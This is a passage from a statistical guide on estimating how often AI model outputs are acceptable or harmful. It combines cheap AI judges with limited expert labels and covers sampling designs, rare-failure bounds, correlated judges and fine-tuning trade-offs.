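| 18% / 2% (scores are backwards) | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

If the scores are useless, the company loses more precision than accurate scores would have added. If the scores are backwards, it would have done better to drop the judge and spend all its money on physicians. The halfway policy gives up only a small part of the gain and avoids about half or more of the loss.

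Overconfidence is more dangerous than underconfidence. If an answer should have a 4% chance of review but gets 1%, its contribution to the variance quadruples. If it gets 16%, the company wastes some money, but the extra chance of review doesn't make its estimate less precise. Angelopoulos and colleagues derived a limit on the damage from a badly estimated policy. The limit stays small as long as the policy isn't overconfident about items with large errors. Making every score less confident doesn't fully solve the problem, because the policy would then come close to sending everything to the expert.

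In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) showed that the problem occurs in real data. When they trained the prediction model for the Biden survey on little data, sampling by uncertainty gave a smaller effective sample size than sampling every item at the same rate. They also used GPT-4o's stated confidence to choose texts for human labeling in studies of political bias, politeness and misinformation. Sampling directly by this confidence often produced wide intervals, because GPT-4o was overconfident and some texts had very little chance of review.

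They remedy this by choosing a point between the targeted policy and a single rate. They estimate the variance at each point, using error estimates from a burn-in or earlier data, and pick the point with the lowest variance. Since those error estimates can also be wrong, they then look for the point that performs best under the worst errors within a set range. The method stays close to a single rate when the burn-in is small and moves toward full targeting as the error estimates improve.

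In their experiments, this method was essentially never worse than either extreme and sometimes much better than both. Some of that advantage may come from the path they recommend, which blends the two policies by multiplying powers of their probabilities. For yes-or-no labels with accurate scores, the halfway point on this path between sampling in proportion to u(x) and using a single rate is the √u(x) rule. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if the user sets the range of possible errors badly, the policy can end up too close to a single rate or too far from it.

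A company can also use human labels to learn how well the judge's stated confidence predicts its errors. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, ask a language model for a label and then for the probability that the label is correct. As human labels arrive, they train a small model to predict the squared error from the stated confidence, and they choose items for human labeling with probability proportional to the square root of the predicted error. If the judge is wrong on 15% of the answers where it states 99% confidence, the small model can detect this. The method reduced the number of human labels needed by over 25% in each of three settings (politeness, bias and views on global warming).

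They also use power tuning, and they describe the resulting estimate as never worse than one that ignores the model's labels. That guarantee compares two estimates from the same sample of human labels, so if the sample was chosen badly, the estimate can still be worse than one from sampling at a single rate.

Retraining the prediction model also helps. When Zrnic and Candès started with a model trained on just 10 survey responses, targeting without retraining could do worse than using a single rate. With retraining after every 100 new responses, targeting gave a saving of about 30% to 35% over the single rate.

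With about 220 physician labels, the medical company can't learn a detailed error curve. It would be safer to sort answers into two or three broad groups, move each group's sampling rate partway toward a single rate, and set a minimum rate for every group. The minimum matters because a small sample can make the judge look perfect. If physicians read 50 easy answers in a burn-in, there is a 36% chance that they agree with the judge on all of them, and the formula would then send no more easy answers to physicians.

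A small sample can also make the final interval too narrow. In the company's design, physicians read 56 easy answers, and about one time in three they would find no disagreements among them. The company would then report a standard error of roughly 1.8 points instead of 2.0. Ma and Candès saw a related problem in their protein data. With fewer than about 500 labels, the intervals from both targeted methods sometimes missed the true value more often than they should.

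## What changes when failures are rare?

So far, the company has wanted to know how often physicians would accept its model's answers, and both verdicts were common. Suppose it now asks how often a conversation contains advice that could seriously injure a patient, and the true rate is about one in a thousand. The AI judge has screened a large archive of transcripts and flagged 1% of them. Physicians would find 8% of the flagged transcripts harmful, and 0.02% of the unflagged ones:

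| | Share of transcripts | Harmful within the group | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1% | 8% | 0.08% |
| Unflagged | 99% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.10% |

The company knows only the 1%. If it has physicians read 1,000 random transcripts, at a cost of $20,000, it can expect to find one harmful transcript, with a 37% chance of finding none. The standard error of the estimated harm rate is 0.10 percentage points, as large as the rate.

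Correcting the judge's average hardly helps. The judge agrees with physicians on 99% of transcripts, but 92% of its flags are false alarms, and ρ² is only 0.06. The standard error from the same random sample would be 0.097 points with power tuning, but the false alarms would raise it to 0.31 if λ were fixed at 1.

Choosing which transcripts physicians read helps much more. Under Neyman allocation, which uses each group's size and standard deviation, physicians label about 160 flagged transcripts and 840 unflagged ones. The company estimates the harmful share in each group, then weights the flagged share by 1% and the unflagged share by 99%. The standard error falls to 0.053 points, which would take about 3,600 labels if the transcripts were chosen at random.

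That is still half of the rate the company is trying to estimate. About 84% of the variance comes from the unflagged group, because the group is so large that one harmful transcript among the 840 sampled from it raises the estimate by 0.12 points, more than the entire true rate. One among the 160 flagged transcripts raises it by 0.006 points. About 85% of the time, physicians will find no harmful transcripts in the unflagged sample, and the estimate will typically be 0.02 points too low. In most other cases they will find one, and the estimate will be about 0.1 points too high.

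The exact split matters less than having a good number of labels in both groups. Dividing the labels evenly would give a standard error of 0.064 points. A more informative judge would help more than a better split. If its scores also picked out another 4% of transcripts that contained three quarters of the failures it had missed, there would be three groups, and the standard error would fall to 0.038 points.

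A precise estimate would still be expensive. Keeping the relative error within 20% takes roughly 100 positive labels, according to The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019), which discusses videos that violate a platform's policies. At one failure in a thousand, that means 100,000 random labels, or $2 million at the physicians' price. Neyman allocation with the original two groups would reduce that to about 28,000 labels.

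### What a clean sample shows

Suppose physicians find nothing harmful in the 840 unflagged transcripts. The usual formula estimates the variance from the labels, which are all the same, so it gives a standard error of zero. The interval then runs from 0% to 0%, as if the judge never missed a failure.

A valid upper limit is the highest failure rate at which a clean sample would not be too surprising. If the rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent labels is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

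upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the *rule of three*. For 840 labels, the upper limit is 0.36% with 95% confidence, which is 18 times the true rate among unflagged transcripts. The lower limit stays at zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Clopper–Pearson, the exact method for such intervals, needs an extremely large sample to give a lower limit above zero when harmful outputs are rare.

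*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety benchmarks, which test a model with prompts meant to provoke harmful output. If a model gave no harmful responses to the 520 prompts in one benchmark, AdvBench, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts would get this result 59% of the time, and one that fails half as often would get it 77% of the time, so the result does little to tell them apart. Reducing the 59% to below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts.

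These figures assume independent trials, but benchmark prompts often come in families built from one template. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 within families, Kaur's adjustment counts 520 prompts as about 270 independent ones. Transcripts from the same patient could have a similar effect.

Combining the two groups can hide the problem. If physicians find 13 harmful transcripts among the 160 flagged ones and none among the 840 unflagged ones, the usual formula gives an estimate of 0.08% and an interval from about 0.04% to 0.12%. The interval happens to contain the true rate, but its width reflects only the uncertainty about flagged transcripts. If the judge missed five times as many failures, as might happen after a developer trained the model against the judge, the overall rate would be 0.18%, and physicians would still find no unflagged failures 43% of the time. In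 those cases, the company would report much the same interval as before, and it would almost always exclude the true rate.

In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) found that intervals failed in this way on real data. They took 142,404 credit card transactions with known labels, 223 of them fraudulent, and simulated 1,000 studies that each sampled labels for 2.5% of the transactions. Three methods were more likely to sample transactions for which a fraud model's predictions were uncertain or the labels were expected to be informative. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate in 63%, 65% and 82% of the studies. When every transaction was equally likely to be sampled, the intervals contained the true rate in 92% of the studies, whether or not the estimate used the model's predictions.

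Wu and colleagues suspect that frauds the model scored as safe made the problem worse. The model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%. The targeted methods spread half their sampling probability evenly, so every transaction had at least about a 1.25% chance of selection. A fraud with that minimum chance would count 80 times if selected, raising the estimate by more than a third of the true rate. If a sample contains none of these frauds, both the estimate and its standard error can be too small. Even random sampling found only five or six frauds per study on average, too few for the normal approximation to be reliable.

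For a rare failure, the company should therefore report the number of failures found in each group and an exact upper limit for the unflagged group, alongside any combined estimate.

### Finding, estimating and bounding

The company may want to find harmful transcripts, estimate how common they are, or show that they are rarer than some limit. Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, separated finding from estimating. In their terms, "active search" tries to uncover as many members of a class as possible, and "active surveying" tries to predict the proportion that belongs to it. With 1,000 physician labels, the three aims lead to different allocations:

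| Aim | Flagged | Unflagged | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find failures | 1,000 | 0 | 80 harmful transcripts |
| Estimate the rate | 160 | 840 | 13 harmful transcripts, standard error of 0.053 points |
| Bound the rate from above | 100 | 900 | 8 harmful transcripts, upper limit of about 0.56% |

Reading only flagged transcripts gives engineers the most failures to study and fix, but it provides no information about the failures the judge misses, which here are a fifth of all failures. It also costs another $20,000, because the judge would first have to screen 100,000 transcripts to supply 1,000 flags.

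The upper limit in the last row adds separate 97.5% limits for the two groups and assumes that physicians find no unflagged failures. The Neyman split would give almost the same limit, 0.57%, and a simple random sample of 1,000 transcripts with one failure would give 0.47%. So the judge's flags help the company nearly halve its standard error, but they don't help it prove that harm is rare. Proving that requires physicians to read many unflagged transcripts. Showing that fewer than 0.05% of these are harmful would take about 6,000 labels with no failures among them, costing $120,000. Even if the true rate were 0.02%, there would be only a 30% chance of finding no failures in all 6,000.

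Lawyers face this problem when they use software to search documents for a lawsuit. They can sample the unreviewed documents to estimate *elusion*, the proportion of those documents that are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence when about half of the documents are relevant. That margin would be far too wide for a rate of 0.02%, although a sample of this size with no relevant documents would give an upper limit of 0.125%.

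The company might also want to know the judge's recall, the share of all failures it catches, which is 80% here. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that the number of random labels needed to estimate recall is inversely proportional to the failure rate. By its formula, a standard error of 5 percentage points would take about 64,000 labels in this example.

They address this by choosing items in stages. After each batch of labels, the method updates a model of which items are likely to be positive and uses it to decide which items' labels would reduce the variance most. The estimate again uses inverse-probability weights. The method matched or beat four others in six of seven test cases.

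### Rare violations on large platforms

Social media companies have measured rare failures in this way for years, with far larger budgets than the medical company's. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (2020), Torabi, Arora and colleagues at Facebook described a system for estimating how much violating content remains after automatic removal. For some policies, the violation rate was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Human reviewers could label about 1,000 items a day for each policy, and on many days they found no violations. For these policies, the social network gave regulators an upper bound, which was the top of a 95% interval.

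The network had calculated its intervals by *bootstrapping*, which draws repeated samples from the labeled items and records how much the estimate varies. If the labeled items include no violations, the repeated samples don't either, so the upper bound is zero.

The simpler of two replacements sorts items into five to ten groups by classifier score. Before counting the labels, it adds one imaginary violation and one imaginary non-violation, divided equally among the groups, so that a group with no observed violations still gets a rate above zero. It then estimates each group's violation rate and weights the groups by their share of all content.

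Torabi and colleagues tested the methods on simulated labels. For a policy with a true violation rate of 0.03%, with more than 20,000 labels, the new methods' upper bounds fell below the true rate in about 2.5% of cases, as intended, while bootstrapped bounds did so more often. With 30,000 labels, or about a month of reviewing, the average interval was 0.04 percentage points wide, which is wider than the rate itself. Another policy had a higher rate, 0.26%, but its violation rate varied more with the classifier's score. For that policy, the new methods needed 50,000 labels to reach the intended 2.5%, and bootstrapping needed at least 100,000.

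Pinterest wanted a daily estimate, rather than an upper bound, of the share of views that go to violating content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company samples items in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, then corrects for this with inverse-probability weights. In three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5% from week to week.

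Favoring risky content too strongly makes estimates less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels and a violation rate of 0.5%, using the risk score made the intervals 46% narrower. Raising the score to the fourth power made them 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few low-scoring items then had very large weights.

Pinterest can collect so many labels because a language model supplies most of them, and human experts check its work. This makes the bias of cheap labels a serious problem again. If 0.1% of content violates a policy and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content, about half of the content it flags is harmless. Dobi and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-positive rate exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured violation rate, or 0.01% for a measured rate of 0.1%. By the rule of three, showing that the model stays below this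 threshold would take about 30,000 items that experts have labeled harmless, with none flagged by the model.

Changes in how people review content can also affect a measured rate more than sampling error does. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) give a rate of 0.09–0.11% for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram, up from 0.06–0.07% in the previous quarter. Meta attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and review workflows, which changed how people labeled the samples.

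### Making failures more common

A developer who can run the model freely doesn't have to wait for failures to appear in ordinary use. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) studied failures that developers had tried to remove by further training. Their method compares the model's probabilities for each next word fragment before and after this training. It uses the difference to create versions of the model that reverse the training and then go further in that reverse direction, until failures are common enough to count. It then uses the probabilities of the failing outputs to estimate how quickly the failure rate changes across these versions, and extrapolates back to the original model.

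Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates. With at most about 1,000 labeled outputs per estimate, the method could estimate rates near 1 in 100,000. It needs access to both versions of the model, and it measures failures on chosen prompts rather than in an archive of real conversations. The extrapolation can also go wrong if the trend changes. But with direct measurement, just showing that a rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 labeled outputs with no failures among them.

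## What if there are several cheap raters?

The company could also hire crowdworkers, nurses or doctors from other specialties, or use a larger AI model. The best choice depends on price and overlap as well as how often each rater agrees with physicians. By the two-rater rule given earlier, a nurse who charges $5 an answer is worth hiring only if the nurse's verdicts have a correlation above 0.8 with the physicians', while the threshold for a judge that costs $0.20 is 0.2. A second rater also adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

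Suppose the company adds a second $0.20 judge. Power tuning now gives each judge its own weight, and the largest possible saving in expert labels rises from ρ² to

R² = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² − 2ρ₁ρ₂r) / (1 − r²)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two judges' correlations with the physicians and r is their correlation with each other. If both judges rate every answer and the company divides its $5,000 in the best way, the results are:

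| Second judge | ρ₂ | r | Expert labels saved, at most | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 57% | 2.12 |
| Equally good, nearly the same mistakes | 0.76 | 0.90 | 60% | 2.15 |
| Weaker, unrelated mistakes | 0.50 | 0.38 | 63% | 2.10 |
| Equally good, unrelated mistakes | 0.76 | 0.57 | 73% | 1.86 |

The near-copy makes the estimate slightly worse, because it doubles the price of judging an answer and predicts almost nothing new. A much weaker judge with its own mistakes is the better purchase. (Even judges with unrelated mistakes have correlated verdicts, since both follow the physicians to some extent.)

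### How much AI judges overlap

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the truth. Across pairs of judges, the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

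effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges of this kind could never raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation where the judges' errors were independent, the majority vote was right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

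Stronger models can have more correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each model picked the better response 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Six frontier models were worth 1.9. Adding five small open-weight models, which averaged only 66% accuracy, raised this to 3.8.

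The larger group still voted less accurately than the three frontier models, at 91.5% compared with 93.3%. A majority vote counts a weak judge as much as a strong one, so a more independent group can still make more mistakes. A company with some expert labels can avoid this problem by weighting the judges.

Using judges from different developers does not reliably produce independent errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, the average error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. But Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier models from different providers overlapped about as much as those of models from the same provider. Human errors may overlap less. Kohli reports the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes for human annotators, which is a reason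 to consider crowdworkers even when an AI judge is more accurate.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) accounts for such overlap when combining verdicts, without using expert labels. But if every judge makes the same mistake, their votes alone can't reveal it.

### Multiple-prediction-powered inference

Raters with different prices don't all have to see the same answers. Suppose the second judge is a larger model that costs $2 an answer, and its verdicts have a correlation of 0.87 with the physicians' and 0.75 with the small judge's. With $5,000, the company could choose among these designs:

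| Design | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Small judge on every answer | 2.12 |
| Large judge on every answer | 2.23 |
| Both judges on every answer | 2.20 |
| Small judge on every answer, large judge on about a fifth | 1.99 |

In the last design, about 170 answers go to a physician and both judges, 356 go to both judges, and 2,220 go only to the small judge. The small judge's average comes from a large sample, the large judge's scores on a smaller sample improve that average, and the physicians' labels correct the remaining error.

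*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents MultiPPI, a method for finding such designs. The user first lists the groups of raters that can label an item together and the price of each group. A group's price need not be the sum of its members' prices. For example, if one rater is a model's verdict after 500 words of reasoning, adding the same model's verdict after 125 words costs little extra.

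The method then needs a covariance matrix, a table of how much each rater's labels vary and how closely each pair of raters' labels vary together. The user estimates it from items that every rater has labeled, or from an earlier dataset. For one expert and four judges, the matrix has 15 separate entries, so a small sample gives poor estimates of some of them. Cowen-Breen and colleagues got the best results with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard technique that pulls noisy entries toward a simpler pattern.

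Next, an optimizer chooses how many items n_I each group I will label and what weight each rater's labels get in that group. The final estimate adds up the groups' weighted averages. Across all groups, the weights on the expert label must sum to 1, and the weights on each judge must sum to 0. If a judge scores every answer 0.06 too high, the error therefore cancels. Subject to this condition, the optimizer minimizes

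variance = sum over groups of (variance of the group's weighted labels) / n_I

while keeping the total cost, the sum of c_I × n_I, at or below the budget. The covariance matrix supplies every variance in this formula. Standard software can solve the problem if it may use fractional numbers of items, which the method then rounds down. The budget is a hard limit for every run, whereas the random policies described earlier meet theirs only on average.

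If the covariance matrix is known, no method within the budget, including biased and nonlinear ones, has a lower worst-case mean squared error than MultiPPI over all distributions with that matrix. As the budget grows and the estimate of the matrix improves, MultiPPI with an estimated matrix approaches the same precision. For smaller samples, Cowen-Breen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from errors in the matrix, but the limit is very loose when two raters are nearly redundant. As with a single judge, a poor estimate of the inputs causes no bias if the final labels are new. Their experiments reused the labels, which introduces a small bias.

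### How the best mix changes with the budget

As with one judge, the best proportions don't depend on the budget if the company can buy more of every kind of label, but they do if the number of expert labels is fixed. Suppose physicians and both judges have already rated 250 answers, and the company can now buy only more AI verdicts. If it has less than about $210, it should spend everything on the small judge, which predicts more of the variation in the physicians' verdicts per dollar. If it has $2,000, it should have the small judge rate about 4,120 more answers and the large judge rate about 590 of those, spending nearly 60% of the money on the large judge. By then, most of the remaining variance comes from the 250-label correction, and the large judge reduces that variance by predicting the physicians' verdicts better.

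All three experiments in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* had this structure, with 250 fully labeled items and a separate budget for AI judges. The largest budget was the price of 2,000 queries to the most expensive judge. Each result is an average over 500,000 simulated trials.

The first experiment estimated how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred Claude 2.1 to an early GPT-4 Turbo. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with relative prices of 0.30 and 1.25. Among the simpler methods, Flash alone did best at low budgets, and the two together did best at high budgets. Pro alone was never the best choice, because it cost four times as much as Flash and its correlation with the human votes was no higher.

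The second experiment estimated the share of correct solutions among 500 attempts at olympiad math problems. The four judges were the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, interrupted after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words of reasoning. MultiPPI relied on the 125-word version at low budgets. At higher budgets, it moved toward a cascade, in which some versions were used to correct others. Longer reasoning raised the correlation with the true labels but did not remove the bias, so the correction still had to do that.

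In the third experiment, one to three copies of a cheap model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, debated whether biographies of 524 computer scientists agreed with known facts. Adding a debater improved accuracy more than adding a second round of debate. The "expert" label was the majority of five verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so this test measures how well the method reproduces a stronger AI's opinion, not a person's.

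MultiPPI had a lower mean squared error than every simpler method at every budget in all three experiments. At the largest budgets in the biography test, its nominal 95% intervals were slightly too narrow, containing the true value about 94% of the time. With only 10 fully labeled items, it still had the lowest error, but every method's intervals missed the true value far too often.

### Asking the same judge again

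An AI judge can score the same answer differently each time, so a company can also spend money on repeated queries. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, divide these queries among answers to keep the largest error in any answer's average score small. After some initial queries for every answer, their method gives each new query to the answer with the highest ratio of estimated score variance to queries so far. An answer whose scores have four times the variance of another's ends up with about four times as many queries.

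They tested this on 1,000 responses with two small judges and four qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. They report saving about half of the queries. In four of the eight combinations of judge and quality, 50,000 queries did at least as well as an even split of 100,000, and in the other four they fell somewhat short. Even 50,000 queries is 50 per response. At $0.20 per query, that would cost $10 per response, half as much as a physician's verdict.

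*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to several judges. The best judge for each answer is the one with the lowest product of price and variance. If a $0.20 judge has a variance of 4 on an answer and a $2 judge has a variance of 0.5, the products are 0.8 and 1.0, so all queries about that answer should go to the cheaper judge. Each answer's share of the budget should be proportional to its best judge's product if the goal is to minimize the largest error, or to the square root of that product if the goal is to minimize the total squared error.

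Both methods assume that a judge's scores are right on average. They reduce the noise around that average but not the judge's bias relative to experts. If a judge accepts an answer with a missing dosage warning on 90 of 100 tries, neither method will correct that error.

The experiments could not reveal this problem. Saha and colleagues measured error against the judge's own average over 30 ratings. Lee and colleagues kept only items for which three judges' most common scores matched, and used that score as the truth. Even so, their errors leveled off above zero, possibly because the judges' averages differed from the consensus. They acknowledge that if bias remains, the true score may be impossible to recover without other information.

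Querying a judge repeatedly can still make it more useful, because averaging its scores reduces the random part of its disagreement with physicians and so raises ρ. The company would then correct the averaged score with physician labels, as before.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no single expert can provide the full label. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a case is not heart disease without knowing the correct diagnosis. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such judgments, which it calls *complementary labels*.

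Suppose a model assigns each case to one of four fields: heart, lungs, digestion or nerves. The company sends each case to one of four specialists, chosen at random, who says only whether it belongs to their field. A "yes" is a full label, and a "no" rules out one wrong field. When the model is right, its answer is never the field ruled out. When it is wrong, its answer is one of three wrong fields, each equally likely to be the one ruled out, so it escapes two times in three. If A is the model's accuracy and q is the share of "no" cases in which its answer escapes, then

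q = A + (1 − A) × 2/3, which gives A = 3q − 2

With K fields, the estimated accuracy is (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where q is the share of cases in which the model's answer escapes. If there are four fields and the answer escapes in 270 of 300 cases, q is 90% and the estimated accuracy is 70%. Counting escapes as correct answers would have overstated the accuracy by 20 points.

The estimate is unbiased but imprecise. Its variance is (A + K − 2)(1 − A) divided by the number of "no" verdicts. In this example, the standard error is 5.2 points, compared with 2.6 from 300 full labels. To match the precision of full labels, you need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many "no" verdicts, which is almost four times as many here.

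A quarter of the specialists' verdicts will be "yes" on average, so 400 cases yield about 100 full labels and 300 complementary ones. Yin and colleagues average the estimates from the two kinds of label, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. The estimate from full labels gets a weight of 56%, and the combined standard error is 3.4 points, the same as 178 full labels alone would give. A maximum-likelihood version gave nearly identical results in their tests.

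The company could also pass each case from one specialist to the next until the field is known. That takes 2.25 verdicts per case on average, so 400 verdicts would again give about 178 full labels. The random method does better when the model is more than 70% accurate, and worse below that.

On a set of medical abstracts sorted by disease, adding complementary labels lowered the standard error from 0.96 points to 0.73. On 3,269 Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, where the model was right about a fifth of the time, the standard error fell only from 2.89 points to 2.59.

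Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' verdicts from known answers, so these tests did not include human mistakes. The formula magnifies such mistakes. If specialists wrongly rule out the model's correct answer in 1% of the "no" cases, the estimated accuracy falls by 3 points with four fields and by 15 points with sixteen.

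## Should expert labels improve the cheap judge or correct it?

So far the company has left its judges unchanged and used physician labels only to measure their errors. It could also use some of those labels to improve a judge, for example by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on answers that physicians have rated.

Suppose the company has n physician labels and fine-tunes the judge on s of them, leaving n − s for the correction. If judge labels are so cheap that their number is no constraint, the corrected estimate has

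variance = Var(H − G_s) / (n − s)

where G_s is the judge's label after training on s physician labels. Moving a label from correction to training lowers the numerator, because the judge improves, but it also lowers the denominator.

### Why the same label can't do both jobs

The company can't reliably avoid this choice by fine-tuning the judge on every label and then measuring the gap on the same answers. Suppose the judge memorizes the physicians' verdicts on those answers and learns nothing else. The measured gap is then zero, with a standard error of zero, and the company reports the judge's average with its full 6-point bias.

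Real training memorizes less than this, but the problem remains. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested the shortcut while estimating how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015. They trained a model on all the labeled plots of land and corrected it with the same plots. The resulting 90% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time, although the shortfall shrank with more labels. Intervals computed without any correction did worse.

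### An example with a learning curve

Suppose the company has 240 physician labels. Before fine-tuning, the gap between the judge and the physicians has a variance of about 0.096. Assume that fine-tuning could eventually lower this to 0.036, and that the first 50 labels would achieve half of the possible improvement:

Var(H − G_s) = 0.036 + 0.060 / (1 + s/50)

A slower learner might need 500 labels to get halfway. The standard errors, in percentage points, would be:

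| Labels for fine-tuning | Labels for correction | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 40 | 200 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| 100 | 140 | 2.00 | 2.48 |
| 150 | 90 | 2.38 | 3.02 |
| 200 | 40 | 3.46 | 4.44 |

For the fast learner, the best split uses about 45 labels for fine-tuning. This helps as much as having about 37 more physician labels, worth $740, before subtracting the cost of training. Fine-tuning on 100 labels would gain the company nothing, and fine-tuning on 200 would be worse than using the physicians' average alone, which has a standard error of 2.96 points.

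The slow learner isn't worth fine-tuning at all. Moving the first label from correction to fine-tuning raises the variance by a fraction of about 1/n, or 0.42% here, so fine-tuning on that label must lower the variance of the gap by more than this. It does so by 1.25% for the fast learner but only 0.125% for the slow one. With these curves, the company should use all its labels for correction if it has fewer than 80 and a fast learner, or fewer than 800 and a slow one.

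Using every label for fine-tuning makes sense mainly when the company doesn't need an average, for instance if it wants the judge to screen individual answers before patients see them. For estimating an average, the uncorrected judge would be better only if its remaining bias were below about 1.9 points, and the company can't check that without holding some labels back.

### Fine-tuning followed by correction

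Wang, Ye and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference Using Large Language Models with Limited Human Data*, worked out the best split in general and tested it on wine reviews. They also changed what the fine-tuning minimizes.

Training a model to predict scores usually minimizes the mean squared error. Suppose one judge rates every answer exactly 6 points too high on a 100-point scale, while another is right on average but always 3 points too high or too low. Their mean squared errors are 36 and 9, so ordinary training would favor the second judge. But a single expert label is enough to measure a constant error, and the correction then removes it. After correction, the first judge's scores have no error, while the second judge's errors still have a variance of 9. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their model to minimize the variance of its errors, regardless of their average. They note that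 the two objectives produce essentially the same model when there is plenty of data and the model can easily shift all its predictions up or down.

This argument assumes a fixed number of expert labels. When each answer has its own independent chance of review, as in the design by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the variance depends on the judge's mean squared error, so a constant error raises it somewhat. The company should subtract a rough estimate of that constant error from the judge's scores beforehand.

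The wine data consisted of about 120,000 reviews by professional critics, with ratings from 80 to 100. The task was to estimate the average rating, using a small language model that predicted each rating from the review's text. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on up to 5,000 reviews and measured its errors on 5,000 others. The variance of the errors closely followed a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts performance from the amount of training data:

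Var(H − G_s) = a × s^(−α) + b, with a = 10.21, α = 0.21 and b = 1.98

Doubling the training data lowers the first term by about 14%, and no amount of data brings the variance below b. Under this law, the best s solves

α × n = (α + 1) × s + (b/a) × s^(α+1)

If b were zero, the best share for fine-tuning would be α/(α + 1), or 17%, for any number of labels. With a positive b, the best share is smaller and falls as n grows; for 10,000 labels it is 10.3%. Wang and colleagues tried shares from 0% to 95% in steps of 5 percentage points and found the narrowest intervals at about 10%. The exact share matters little because, under the fitted law, using 5% or 20% would raise the variance by only 3% or 4%.

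The law always recommends some fine-tuning because it predicts infinite error when s is zero. That prediction suits a model that can't rate wine before training. A company whose judge already works should also compare the recommended split against using no fine-tuning.

Compared with the plain average of the same number of expert ratings, the method had these savings:

| Expert ratings | Measured saving | Standard error of the saving (points) | Saving implied by the fitted law |
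|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66% | 16 | about 30% |
| 3,000 | 55% | 21 | about 40% |
| 5,000 | 46% | 25 | about 43% |
| 10,000 | 55% | 21 | about 48% |

The last column is a rough calculation based on a rating variance of about 9, which is roughly the value implied by Wang and colleagues' finding that the method stopped beating the plain average when fine-tuning used about 60% of the labels. Each measured saving comes from only 20 runs, and the 66% is probably partly luck, since a model trained on fewer reviews should save less. Training on the variance instead of the mean squared error lowered the variance of the final estimate by 18% to 54%, but those figures are at least as uncertain.

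The savings also exclude the 10,000 extra ratings used to fit the law. Wang and colleagues believe about 1,000 would be enough, and they describe a way to take them from the main budget. The user fine-tunes on successively larger batches, measures the spread of errors on a fixed validation set each time, and refits the law. Fine-tuning stops once the batch reaches or exceeds the recommended size.

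The evidence against skipping the correction is clearer. With 10,000 ratings, a model fine-tuned on all of them and left uncorrected had a typical error of 0.051 rating points, compared with 0.022 for the plain average and 0.015 for fine-tuning followed by correction.

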